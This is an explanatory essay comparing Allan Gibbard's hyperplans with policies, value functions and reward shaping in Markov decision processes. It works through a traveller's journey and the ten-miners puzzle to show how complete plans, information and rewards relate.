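# Hyperplans and complete policies in sequential decision-making

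## What hyperplans and policies are

A hyperplan is a complete plan for action that covers every occasion on which anyone could have a choice and sorts the options into those it permits and those it rules out. The philosopher Allan Gibbard introduced the term in *Thinking How to Live* (2003), a book about what people are thinking when they judge that they ought to do something. Researchers who study sequential decision-making (choice in several steps, where earlier steps affect later ones) use a similar object called a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state an agent may be in. They often derive the policy from a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state or action onward. Policies and value functions are basic concepts in decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.

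Gibbard wanted to explain a kind of judgment, whereas the theory of policies is mostly about finding and computing good behaviour. But a hyperplan and a policy are both functions that take a situation of choice and return something about the options in it, so one can write both down for the same small problem and see where they differ.

### Why Gibbard needed complete plans

Seth Yalcin's *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022) introduces Gibbard's formal machinery with two thoughts that Sherlock Holmes might have: that it is not too late to catch the train, and that he ought to pack. The first is a belief about how the world is. Philosophers standardly represent such a belief by taking all the possibilities compatible with what Holmes believes and checking whether he can still catch the train in every one. A realist about norms would treat the second thought the same way, as another belief about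 the facts. Gibbard holds instead that Holmes could settle every question of fact and still have to settle what to do. Thinking that he ought to pack is also different from wanting to pack, since, as Yalcin points out, Holmes can think he ought to pack while preferring not to.

Gibbard is an expressivist, so he explains normative words by the state of mind a speaker expresses with them rather than by a special kind of fact they describe. For Gibbard that state is planning, and to think that one ought to pack is, roughly, to plan to pack. A set of possible worlds represents only how things might be, so he adds hyperplans to the model to represent plans. A hyperplan settles every question about what is okay to do, just as a possible world settles every question of fact. Gibbard models a person's state of planning, which is usually incomplete, by the hyperplans it leaves open. Holmes thinks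 he ought to pack if, in every situation he might be in for all he believes, all of those hyperplans permit only options that involve packing.

Gibbard also needs the notion of a complete plan for an argument in the fifth chapter of *Thinking How to Live*, which Adam Morton describes in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*. The argument uses "hyperstates", the consistent ways of filling out a person's present state of mind until she has a belief on every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. Under the principle of commitment, a person is already committed to whatever holds in all of these completions. Gibbard uses this principle to argue that everyone, whatever their views on what to do, is committed to the claim that being okay supervenes on plain matters of fact, which means that two acts cannot differ in whether they are okay unless they also differ in some factual respect.

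Gibbard's equation of normative judgment with planning is contested. T. M. Scanlon rejected the simple version, on which believing that one ought to do something just is deciding to do it, and Gibbard conceded the point in 2006. He proposed instead that to believe a person ought to do something is to require it of oneself for the hypothetical case of being in exactly that person's situation. Yalcin doubts that even this closes the gap between deciding how to act and judging what is permissible. He sketches an alternative that keeps hyperplans but drops the claim that normative judgment is a kind of decision. Someone who rejects Gibbard's account of the nature of ought-judgments can therefore still use hyperplans to describe their content.

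### Gibbard's definition

The formal definition comes on page 100 of Gibbard's book. A situation *s* is a triple (*w*, *i*, *t*), where *w* is a world, *i* is an agent in that world and *t* is a time at which the agent has a choice of what to do. Each situation comes with a set *a*(*s*) of alternatives, and these are the maximally specific acts open to the agent there. A hyperplan *p* assigns to each situation *s* a non-empty subset *p*(*s*) of *a*(*s*). In symbols, for every *s*:

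∅ ≠ *p*(*s*) ⊆ *a*(*s*)

The plan permits the options in *p*(*s*) and rules out the rest. The subset has to be non-empty because a plan that ruled out everything would leave the agent with nothing to do. A hyperplan doesn't include a ranking of the options or reasons for permitting some and not others. It doesn't have to be sensible either, so a function that permits only the most disastrous act in every situation is still a hyperplan.

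The triple includes an agent because a hyperplan covers other people's choices as well as the planner's own, including the choices of people who never exist. This is because Gibbard treats an opinion about what someone else ought to do as a plan for being in that person's position. Holmes's opinion about what Watson ought to do, for example, is Holmes's plan for being in Watson's position.

Gibbard explains the same idea informally earlier in the book, on page 56. Adopting the plan involves, for each option, "either rejecting the alternative or rejecting rejecting it" (quoted in Yalcin 2016, *Expressivism by Force*). To reject rejecting an option is to permit it, which is different from choosing it. For example, someone who takes the bus but would have been just as content with the train rejects ruling out the train, even though she doesn't choose it. Someone who has never considered the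 train has neither ruled it out nor rejected ruling it out. A hyperplan leaves no option undecided in this way.

A hyperplanner is an imaginary person with a complete plan. Mark Schroeder wrote in 2008 that Gibbard assumes a hyperplanner is always decided either to do an act or not to do it. Yalcin replies that a hyperplan may permit both doing the act and not doing it. The hyperplanner has no open questions about which acts are okay, but may still have to pick one of them.

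Philosophers also disagree about what a hyperplan is. On Yalcin's reading, Gibbard takes hyperplans to be states of mind, specifically the states of total decision that idealized hyperplanners would be in. Yalcin finds this circle "rather tight", since it models normative states of mind with other normative states of mind. He prefers to build hyperplans out of sets and possible worlds. He treats an option as the set of centered worlds (worlds with an agent and a time marked in them) in which the agent takes that option. A hyperplan is then a function. In the 2016 paper, it takes a set of available options and returns a subset of it. In the 2022 chapter, it takes the centered world itself, which is closer to Gibbard's own wording. Gibbard replies that every theory of content leaves something unexplained, including those of his opponents, who start from truth where he starts from agreement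 and disagreement. Yalcin thinks this defence shows at most that the two views are equally good. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with policies, because both philosophers accept the function, which is what the comparison is about.

### Markov decision processes, policies and values

The usual setting for policies is the Markov decision process, a model of choice over time with four ingredients:

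- a set of states;
- for each state *s*, a set *A*(*s*) of available actions;
- transition probabilities *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that the agent ends up in state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*;
- rewards *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the number the agent receives on making that move.

The Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, is that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. The textbook treatment is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Flemming (2024) calls it the standard book for introductory courses but complains of missing proofs and loosely stated theorems, which he sets out to repair in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*.

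A deterministic policy π assigns each state *s* a single action π(*s*) from *A*(*s*). A stochastic policy assigns each available action *a* in state *s* a probability π(*a* | *s*), and the probabilities in each state add up to 1. A deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that puts all the probability in each state on one action.

The value V_π(*s*) of a state *s* under a policy π is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows π from then on. Many models give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward *k* steps later by γ to the power *k*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The action value Q_π(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *a* in *s*, whatever π would have it do there, and follows π afterwards. Comparing Q_π(*s*, *a*) with V_π(*s*) therefore shows whether a single departure from π would increase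 the expected total reward.

Write V∗(*s*) for the highest value that any policy attains from *s*, and Q∗(*s*, *a*) for the value of taking *a* in *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Optimal action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q∗(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × ( *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × max Q∗(*s′*, *a′*) )

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*, and the maximum over all actions *a′* available in *s′*. The term *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for taking *a* in *s* and landing in *s′*. The term max Q∗(*s′*, *a′*) is the value of the best action in *s′*, which includes all later rewards, assuming the agent makes no mistakes from then on. The factor γ discounts that value by one step. Since the agent may not know in advance where it will land, the equation weights the result for each *s′* by its probability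 and adds up the results. The value of a state is the value of its best action, V∗(*s*) = max Q∗(*s*, *a*).

Q∗ appears on both sides of the equation, so its values must satisfy the equation jointly, and finding them generally requires an algorithm. If the process is certain to end after a few steps, one can simply work out the values backwards from the last choices to the first, because the future is worth 0 once the process has ended.

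### A journey with three points of choice

A traveller starts at Home and has three options. The bus goes to A, the train goes to B, and walking ends the trip with a reward of 4. At A there are three choices: going left or right gives a reward of 10, and waiting gives 6. At B there are two: going left gives 10 and going right gives 8. Every choice at A or B ends the trip. The rides bring no reward, no move involves chance, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

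At A and B the future after the choice is worth 0, and the action values are just the rewards. V∗(A) is therefore 10, and so is V∗(B). At Home the Bellman equation has a single next state to consider for each option:

- Q∗(Home, bus) = 0 + max(10, 10, 6) = 10
- Q∗(Home, train) = 0 + max(10, 8) = 10
- Q∗(Home, walk) = 4

Taking the bus is worth 10 only if the traveller then goes left at A. Under a policy of waiting there, the action value of taking the bus is 6. Under a stochastic policy of going left or waiting with equal probability, it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. All three action values are correct, because an action's value depends on the policy followed afterwards.

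The optimal values give a hyperplan that permits, in each state, every option with the highest Q∗ and rules out the rest. It permits {bus, train} at Home, {left, right} at A and {left} at B. Strictly speaking, this is a small fragment of a hyperplan, since a full one would also cover Watson's options at breakfast. Two hyperplans that differ only about Watson's breakfast count as the same here.

The journey has 18 deterministic policies, because a policy picks one of three options at Home, one of three at A and one of two at B (3 × 3 × 2 = 18). A hyperplan picks a non-empty set of options at each place. Three options have 2³ − 1 = 7 non-empty subsets and two options have 2² − 1 = 3, so there are 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 hyperplans. Permitting the options with the highest value at each place gives one of these, but the other 146 are equally hyperplans under Gibbard's definition. For example, the hyperplan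 that permits only walking at Home, only waiting at A and only right at B is well formed, even though it is a bad plan.

Of the 147 hyperplans, 18 permit a single option everywhere. Yalcin notes that Gibbard (2006) calls such a hyperplan a strategy. On this journey, strategies and deterministic policies match one to one. The other 129 hyperplans permit at least two options somewhere, so no deterministic policy corresponds to them. They correspond instead to set-valued policies, which give a non-empty set of acceptable actions for each state.

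A policy complies with a hyperplan if it never chooses an option that the hyperplan rules out. If a hyperplan permits either the bus or the train, either left or right at A, and only left at B, then 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 deterministic policies comply with it.

All four compliant policies earn 10 from Home. So do three others, which the hyperplan rules out. Under two of these, the traveller takes the bus and goes either left or right at A, but would go right at B. Under the third, the traveller takes the train and goes left at B, but would wait at A. Someone who watched only the actual trip could not tell any of the three from a compliant policy, because the traveller never reaches the place where the policy violates the hyperplan. Even with only three circumstances, requiring compliance in all of them leaves 4 of the 18 policies, whereas testing only the total reward from Home leaves 7.

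Here are the objects side by side for the same journey, with one of the four compliant policies standing in for the rest.

| Object | What it records | Home | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic policy | the one action the agent takes | bus | right | left |
| Stochastic policy | how likely the agent is to take each action | bus ½, train ½ | left ¾, right ¼ | left 1 |
| Optimal state values (V∗) | how much the agent can get from here | 10 | 10 | 10 |
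| Optimal action values (Q∗) | how much each action is worth if the agent acts optimally afterwards | bus 10, train 10, walk 4 | left 10, right 10, wait 6 | left 10, right 8 |
| Hyperplan | which options are okay | {bus, train} | {left, right} | {left} |

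## Stating the circumstances and options a plan must cover

When the traveller gets to A, she knows she is there, so it makes no difference whether her plan depends on where she is or on where she believes she is. But people often have to choose without knowing everything that matters, and then a plan that depends on the facts can permit different options from one that depends on what the agent knows. So anyone who writes down a hyperplan or a policy must first decide what it is a function of.

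### Ten miners and two shafts

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a case taken from Derek Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live. If they block the wrong one, all the water goes to the miners and all ten drown. If they block neither, each shaft fills halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

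Kolodny and MacFarlane give no odds. If the two shafts are equally likely, the numbers of miners saved are:

| Option | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A plan that depends on where the miners are permits only blocking the shaft they are in. A plan that depends on the rescuers' information, and aims to save as many miners as possible on average, permits only blocking neither shaft. So the two plans never permit the same option. The first would always save ten miners, one more than the second, but the rescuers have no way of following it. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider it obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, and expect most reasonable moral views to support this.

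One cannot work out what the rescuers may do from what the first plan permits in each case. If they may do whatever it permits in at least one of the two cases, they may block either shaft, which carries an even chance of losing ten lives. If they may do only what it permits in both, no option is permitted, but a hyperplan has to permit at least one.

The plan that depends on location leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four miners. Wherever the miners are, the ranking is the same as before (the right shaft, then neither, then the wrong shaft), so the plan doesn't change. But blocking either shaft now saves five miners on average, compared with four for blocking neither, so the rescuers should pick one. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote Gibbard himself making the general point in 2005 that what one ought to do in light of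 all the facts reveals only the order of the outcomes, whereas what one ought to do with limited information also depends on the distances between them.

### What the plan can depend on

There are four natural candidates for the input.

| Input | What it contains | In the miners case |
|---|---|---|
| Complete situation | a whole world, an agent and a time | countless inputs, each of which fixes where the miners are |
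| State of a model | the facts the modeller chose to include | two inputs, "miners in A" and "miners in B" |
| History | everything the agent has observed and done so far | one input, until the rescuers learn something |
| Belief state | the agent's probabilities for the states | one number, the probability that the miners are in A |

Gibbard's formal definition uses complete situations, whereas a Markov decision process uses states, each of which groups all the situations that agree on the facts in the model. The standard theory assumes that the agent can see which state she is in. When she gets only clues about the state, modellers use a partially observable Markov decision process, which adds the probability of each observation in each state. A policy for such a process can depend only on the agent's history of actions and observations, or on something she can compute from it, such as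 a belief state.

Suppose that the rescuers have a listening device that points to the right shaft three times out of four, and that its errors are independent. They start at even odds. One reading for A raises the probability of A to 3/4. Blocking A would then save 7.5 miners on average, compared with 9 for blocking neither, so they should still block neither. A second reading for A raises the probability to 9/10. Blocking A now also saves 9 on average, so a plan that permits every option with the highest average permits both. A third reading for A raises the probability to 27/28. Blocking A then saves about 9.6 on average and is the only option the plan permits. If *p* is the probability that the miners are in A, this plan permits only blocking A when *p* is above 0.9, only blocking B when *p* is below 0.1, and only blocking neither in between. At exactly 0.9 it permits blocking A or blocking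 neither, and at exactly 0.1 it permits blocking B or blocking neither.

Three readings can form eight different histories but lead to only four belief states, because the rescuers need to know only how many readings pointed to A. The number of histories doubles with every reading, so planning for long histories takes a lot of computation. Rescuers who want to maximise expected reward can plan with belief states instead without losing any. The history affects the chances of later observations and rewards only through the probabilities of the present states, so two histories that lead to the same belief state give every option the same value.

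A hyperplan can also serve goals other than expected reward. Suppose the rescuers promised the families that they would act on the first reading. If they get one reading for A and one for B, they are back at even odds, whichever came first. But a plan to keep the promise permits only blocking A if the first reading was for A, and only blocking B if it was for B. To write that plan as a function of belief states, the modeller has to add the promise and the first reading to the state.

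### Situations that look the same to the agent

Gibbard defines a hyperplan as a function of complete situations, but he still wants plans that someone can follow. On page 57 of *Thinking How to Live* he writes that "a plan must permit the same alternatives on subjectively equivalent occasions", and he also requires that the same alternatives be available on such occasions. On page 99, just before the formal definition, he gives examples of advice that fails this test. Keeping away from radioactivity is a good plan only for someone who can tell what is radioactive. Nobody can implement "Buy low, sell high", because nobody can tell at the time that a price has reached its low.

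This demand adds a restriction to the formal definition. The miners case has two situations with three options each, so the definition alone allows 7 × 7 = 49 hyperplans. If the rescuers can't tell the two situations apart, only the 7 hyperplans that permit the same options in both meet the demand. The other 42 fail, including the plan to block whichever shaft the miners are in.

Game theorists impose the same restriction on strategies. They group the points at which a player has to move into information sets, putting two points in the same set if she can't tell them apart when her turn comes. A strategy gives one action for each information set. The player must also have the same actions available at every point in a set, since otherwise she could use them to work out where she is. Gibbard's requirement that subjectively equivalent occasions offer the same alternatives has the same purpose.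 Under partial observation, a policy likewise can't differ between two states after the same history. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, defends a more general version of this idea, that a good game-theoretic model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them.

Subjective equivalence doesn't perfectly match information sets, because Gibbard, as far as Yalcin knows, never defines it. Each point belongs to exactly one information set, but groups of situations that look the same to the agent may overlap. The rescuers can't distinguish the present water level from one a millimetre higher, or that one from the next, and so on up the shaft. If every such pair counts as subjectively equivalent, a plan must permit the same options in a dry shaft and a full one. The obvious fix is to count two situations as equivalent only if the agent has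 exactly the same information in both, but then one might as well make the plan a function of the information.

### Holmes and the missed train

Gibbard's model of Holmes pairs each hyperplan that Holmes leaves open with a situation he might be in, and checks whether the hyperplan requires packing there. In his 2022 chapter, Yalcin asks why the model needs pairs. Suppose Holmes leaves open just two pairs, (*s*₁, *h*₁) and (*s*₂, *h*₂), and thinks he ought to pack. The model lets *h*₁ rule out packing in *s*₂ and *h*₂ rule it out in *s*₁, so Holmes leaves open plans that forbid packing in situations he may well be in. Gibbard prevents this when *s*₁ and *s*₂ are subjectively equivalent, because he requires a hyperplan to permit the same options in subjectively equivalent situations. But then it no longer matters which hyperplan goes with which situation, so the model can use two separate sets,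 one for Holmes's factual beliefs and one for his plans.

In Yalcin's version, a hyperplan takes a body of information, which he represents as a set of centered worlds, and returns the permissible options. Holmes thinks he ought to pack if every hyperplan he leaves open, when applied to everything he believes, permits only packing.

Yalcin's main argument for the change is about learning. Holmes thinks that he might still catch the train, and that he ought to pack if he can catch it but needn't if it is too late. When he learns that the train has gone, he stops thinking that he ought to pack. He has only gained information, and his views about what to do in each case seem unchanged.

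In Gibbard's model, gaining information means striking out pairs. Every pair required packing before the news, so every remaining pair still does, and striking out pairs can't lead Holmes to conclude that he needn't pack. The model has to replace his pairs with entirely new ones, as if he had changed his mind about more than the train. An information-based hyperplan gives a simpler account, because the same function can give a different verdict when its input changes. Policies for belief states work the same way. The rescuers follow the same policy throughout as they go from blocking neither shaft to blocking A after three readings.

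Information-based hyperplans also help with a paradox that Kolodny and MacFarlane draw from the miners case. The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Yet it seems true that if the miners are in A, they ought to block A, and that if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid this conclusion by denying that modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q") is valid in general, though they argue that most everyday uses of it survive. A single information-based hyperplan can represent all of the rescuers' opinions without contradiction. Applied to what they know, it permits only blocking neither shaft, but if the supposition that the miners are in A is added, it permits only blocking A, and likewise for B.

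Others dispute the diagnosis. In *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, Dowell claims that a contextualist account of "ought", on which the word's meaning varies with context, handles such puzzles better. In *The If P, Ought P Problem*, Carr argues that information plays two roles in sentences about what one ought to do, and that Kolodny and MacFarlane wrongly predict that the two vary together. Yalcin's hyperplans may be open to a similar objection, since they also take a single body of information that fixes both what the options are and which of them are okay.

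The miners case shows that Yalcin's proposal needs one amendment in any event. Rescuers who think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft and rescuers who are 96 per cent sure they are in A leave open the same two locations, but the first group should block neither shaft and the second should block A. The plan therefore needs probabilities as well as a set of possibilities, unless the possibilities themselves record how confident the rescuers are.

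In his reply to Yalcin in the same volume, Gibbard concedes that hyperplans may as well be functions of an agent's subjective predicament, and that two separate sets are enough to represent what Holmes thinks about his own packing. He doesn't think they are enough to represent Watson's opinion about Holmes, which depends on which pairs of information and hyperplan Watson leaves open. About the train, he agrees that Holmes's hyperplans stay the same and only his information changes, but he thinks one has to be clear about times. If Holmes expects no news, he expects to have to pack, and then the news surprises him. If he thinks news may come, he has no definite view in advance about whether he will have to pack.

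That deals with news that arrives as time passes, but not obviously with Holmes's earlier thought that he needn't pack if it is too late. To have that thought, he only has to suppose that the train has gone. Gibbard could rewrite it as the thought that he needn't pack if he *learns* that it is too late. Kolodny and MacFarlane consider the same rewriting for the miners and think that losing the plain conditional is a significant drawback.

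Yalcin also concludes that a hyperplan has to cover bodies of information that no agent could have, and Gibbard says that he doesn't follow this conclusion. If we take everything Holmes believes before the news and add that the train has gone, the result describes a Holmes who has missed the train and thinks he might still catch it. Nobody could have exactly this total information, since he would have to believe that the train has gone and also believe that he doesn't believe it. Yet Holmes seems able to think about what to do on that supposition, and if he can, a hyperplan has to cover it. Policies for belief states avoid the problem as long as the states don't describe the agent's own beliefs. When the rescuers suppose that the miners are in A, they set *p* to 1, which is a belief state they could be in.

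### Advice from someone who knows more

Making the plan a function of information leaves open whose information to use. Kolodny and MacFarlane imagine an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are either but knows more about how water behaves. If the rescuers block neither shaft, a wall will collapse and all the water will end up in B. If they block A, the sandbags will give way and the water will divide between the shafts, so that one miner drowns. If they block B, all the water will go into A. With even odds on the location, the averages are now different:

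| Information | Block A | Block B | Block neither | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rescuers' | 5 | 5 | 9 | neither |
| The adviser's | 9 | 5 | 5 | block A |
| The adviser's, plus "miners in A" | 9 | 0 | 10 | neither |
| The adviser's, plus "miners in B" | 9 | 10 | 0 | block B |

The adviser tells the rescuers that they ought to block A. Blocking A is neither what they ought to do on the information they had nor the best option given all the facts, wherever the miners are. A single information-based hyperplan gives every row of the table, so the adviser and the rescuers can accept the same hyperplan. Kolodny and MacFarlane still think the adviser is disagreeing with the rescuers, since the adviser would naturally begin with "No". They argue that the adviser would be talking past the rescuers if each party's "ought" were tied to that party's own information.

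A policy doesn't raise this difficulty, because it depends only on what the agent observes, and the adviser's remark is one more observation. If the rescuers trust the remark, their probabilities change, and the policy may prescribe a different action. Kolodny and MacFarlane reject a similar proposal as an account of what "ought" means, partly because an adviser whom the rescuers distrust could still be right about what they ought to do. Someone computing a policy can accept that objection, because a policy isn't an account of what "ought" means.

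### Places the traveller never reaches

A traveller who takes the bus never gets to B, but her policy still includes going left there. If a plan only had to cover the places she reaches while following it, the journey would have six plans: three that begin with the bus (then left, right or waiting), two that begin with the train, and one in which she walks. Each of the 18 deterministic policies also covers the places that its first choice rules out.

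Game theorists define strategies in the same way. A player's strategy gives an action for each of her information sets, including those that her earlier moves rule out. Textbooks commonly describe a strategy as a plan of action, but Rubinstein objects that this interpretation doesn't fit how game theorists use the concept. Somebody who is going to take the bus doesn't need a plan for B. Rubinstein endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy (one that is optimal given the other players' strategies) describes both the player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

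The journey has only one player, but it shows how an entry for B can be such a consideration even though the traveller will never act on it. To judge whether the bus is okay, she has to compare it with the train, and the train's value depends on what she would do at B. If she would go left, the train is worth 10 and ties with the bus. If she would go right, the train is worth 8, so the bus is strictly better.

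Filling in the entry is also useful in practice, because she might board the wrong vehicle and end up at B. A plan that covered only the places on her intended route would not help her there.

It is harder to say what the agent should believe in such places. If the traveller's plan makes it certain that she won't reach B, the probability of being there is 0, and applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, would mean dividing by 0. This hardly matters on the journey, because she can see that she is at B, but in games with hidden information a player at an unexpected point has to form some opinion about how the others got her there. A plan for belief states has an entry for every opinion she might form, but it doesn't settle which one she should have.

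Gibbard includes unreached places for a different reason. His hyperplans represent opinions about what to do in hypothetical cases, and the traveller can think that one should go left at B without expecting to be there. Stovall's *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do* gives the example of what to do if one were Caesar faced with crossing the Rubicon. For Gibbard, being at a place that one's own plan prevents one from reaching is no stranger a case to plan for than being Caesar.

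### Other people's choices

A policy covers the choices of one agent in one model, whereas a hyperplan also covers other people's choices, such as Caesar's. In a model of a bus journey, the driver appears only in the transition probabilities, so whether he turns up for work is a matter of chance. In a hyperplan, his decision whether to turn up is a separate circumstance with its own okay options.

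One can restrict a hyperplan to the situations of one agent that fall under the model. The result is a set-valued policy for the model's states if the hyperplan permits the same options in all situations that belong to the same state. If it doesn't, the model omits something the hyperplan depends on, as with the rescuers' promise. Stovall describes how to cover a restricted group without giving up Gibbard's wider scope. A plan for how members of a department should dress for work becomes a plan for anyone, covering the circumstance of being a member of that department and choosing what to wear.

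In models with several agents, a joint policy says what each agent does. This still differs from a hyperplan, as an example of Yalcin's shows. Someone has poisoned John's puppy and Niko's kitten, and the only antidote costs too much and is enough for just one of them. Jay thinks that John ought to steal it for his puppy and that Niko ought to steal it for his kitten, though he knows that they can't both succeed. His view seems coherent, and a hyperplan can represent it, because a hyperplan has separate entries for John's position and Niko's, and the acts it requires in the two entries don't have to be possible together. Somebody designing a joint policy for John and Niko would need to know what happens when both try to steal the antidote.

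### How finely to describe the options

Gibbard's options are maximally specific acts. To see why, suppose the traveller's plan for B lists "make a turn" as a single option, although left is worth 10 there and right is worth 8. A plan that permits making a turn permits going right, which the hyperplan for the journey rules out, and a plan that forbids it leaves her no permitted option. The option also has no definite value, since it is worth 10 if she always goes left and 9 if she is equally likely to go either way. At A the same description would cause no problem, because left and right are both worth 10 and both okay.

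A plan can safely treat several acts as one option as long as it gives the same verdict on each of them. Whether it does can change with the agent's information. At even odds, the rescuers could treat "block a shaft" as one option, since blocking either shaft saves 5 people on average. After three readings for A, blocking A saves about 9.6 and blocking B about 0.4, so "block a shaft" covers both the only okay option and the worst one.

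Coarse descriptions can also overlap. "Pack" and "take the train" aren't alternatives, because Holmes can do both. Gibbard avoids this by treating packing as something that many specific options have in common. If Holmes may pack the brown bag or the black one, and every other okay option also includes packing, then packing is required. So verdicts on coarse acts follow from verdicts on specific ones, but not the other way round.

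The modeller can also list options that the agent can't recognise. In each situation, the rescuers can physically block the shaft the miners are in. If the modeller lists this as an option, a plan can permit only that option, whichever shaft it is. The plan then permits the same option on subjectively equivalent occasions, but the rescuers can't tell which shaft to block, so they can't follow it, just as nobody can follow "Buy low, sell high". Gibbard therefore requires the agent to be able to recognise the options as well as the occasions. On Yalcin's reading, a hidden door behind a curtain isn't an option for someone who doesn't know about it. "Maximally specific" has to mean something like "as specific as the agent can distinguish".

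Someone with limited time has to list the options herself. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that the concept of a strategy is good enough for the plans of ideal agents, but that for agents with limited powers, constructing the decision problem matters as much as finding the best move in it. If the traveller forgets to list the train at Home, she can compute the values of the bus and the walk perfectly and still not learn that the train was okay.

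## Deriving permissible acts from values, and values from permissible acts

After listing the circumstances and options, a planner still has to decide which options to permit, and Gibbard's definition doesn't specify how. If she has action values, she can permit the highest-valued options in each circumstance. She can also start with a hyperplan and look for rewards that would lead to it. Such rewards always exist in a finite model, but this is so easy to prove that she learns nothing about the plan from their existence.

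### From values to a hyperplan

When a process is certain to end, the planner can work out values and verdicts together, starting with the last choices:

1. Take a place for which she has already dealt with every possible next place.
2. Compute Q∗ for each option there.
3. Permit every option with the highest Q∗ and rule out the rest.
4. Record the highest Q∗ as the value of the place, and move on to an earlier one.

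On the traveller's journey, this gives the hyperplan that permits both rides at Home, left and right at A, and only left at B. If a process can go on forever, there is no last choice to start from. But if the model is finite and γ is below 1, the Bellman equation still has exactly one solution, and she can apply step 3 to that solution.

The hyperplan contains less information than the values. Walking falls 6 short of the best option at Home, waiting falls 4 short at A, and going right falls 2 short at B. The hyperplan rules out all three without recording how bad each one is. If somebody offered the traveller 3 to make one of these mistakes, she could work out from the values that she should accept the offer for going right at B and refuse it for the other two, but she couldn't work this out from the hyperplan for the journey.

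A hyperplan that covers more circumstances can reveal the missing amounts. Suppose the traveller could choose between walking and a gamble that gives her a trip worth 10 with probability *q* and a trip worth nothing otherwise. A plan to maximise expected reward permits only walking if *q* is below 0.4, only the gamble if *q* is above 0.4, and both at exactly 0.4. If the plan permits both because they tie, and not because the planner can't compare them, walking is worth four tenths as much as the best trip. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's general theorem that preferences between gambles, if they meet four conditions, fix the value of every outcome except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Gibbard's full hyperplan covers gambles like the traveller's.

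### Different rewards, same hyperplan

Many reward functions lead to the same hyperplan for the journey. Doubling every reward doesn't change which options are best, and neither does raising the reward for walking from 4 to 9.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved the standard result on such changes. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* the amount

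*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γ × Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

This is potential-based shaping, and it preserves the optimal policies. Suppose A has a potential of 7, B has a potential of 2, and Home and the end of the trip have 0. The bus now brings an immediate reward of 7, but the traveller loses that 7 on leaving A, so going left or right there brings only 3 and the bus is still worth 10. In general, shaping changes the value of every option in *s* by the same amount, −Φ(*s*), so the same options remain best.

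Adding a reward for progress without a matching penalty for losing it can change which plan is best. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a marathon runner who motivates herself by wanting to beat the previous day's time. Unless she is also averse to getting slower, her best plan is to get slower and improve again, over and over.

Raising the reward for walking from 4 to 9 leaves the hyperplan unchanged, but it isn't shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell show that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes that are safe without further assumptions about the process. The new reward for walking isn't safe because it would change the best choice if the rides were unreliable. If both rides broke down half the time, ending the trip with nothing, each would be worth 5, which is better than walking for 4 but worse than walking for 9. Among later refinements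 of the result, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

For a fixed process, one can write down every reward function that leads to a given hyperplan. Choose any value *V*(*s*) for each state. Then choose a shortfall *d*(*s*, *a*) for each option, which is 0 if the hyperplan permits the option and any positive number if it doesn't. The expected reward for each option is then

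*r*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) − γ × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s′*) − *d*(*s*, *a*)

With these rewards the Bellman equation gives Q∗(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) − *d*(*s*, *a*), so the permitted options in each state are exactly those with the highest Q∗. On the journey, the planner can freely choose three values and three shortfalls. There are six free numbers for eight options because each of the two ties (between the rides, and between left and right at A) removes one. Shaping changes the values but not the shortfalls, while raising the reward for walking changes a shortfall.

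Rewards can vary even more if they only have to make one particular policy optimal, since then no ties have to hold. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that the set of such rewards has one dimension for each state-action pair, or eight on the journey. This freedom is a basic difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

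### Rewarding an agent for following the plan

The simplest rewards of this kind have a value of 0 in every state and a shortfall of 1 for every option the hyperplan rules out. The agent then gets 0 for a permitted act and −1 for any other. Here are these "obedience" rewards for the journey, next to the original and shaped rewards. All three sets of rewards lead to the same hyperplan.

| Option | Original reward | Shaped reward | Obedience reward |
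|---|---|---|---|
| Home: bus | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Home: train | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Home: walk | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| A: left | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| A: right | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| A: wait | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| B: left | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| B: right | 8 | 6 | −1 |

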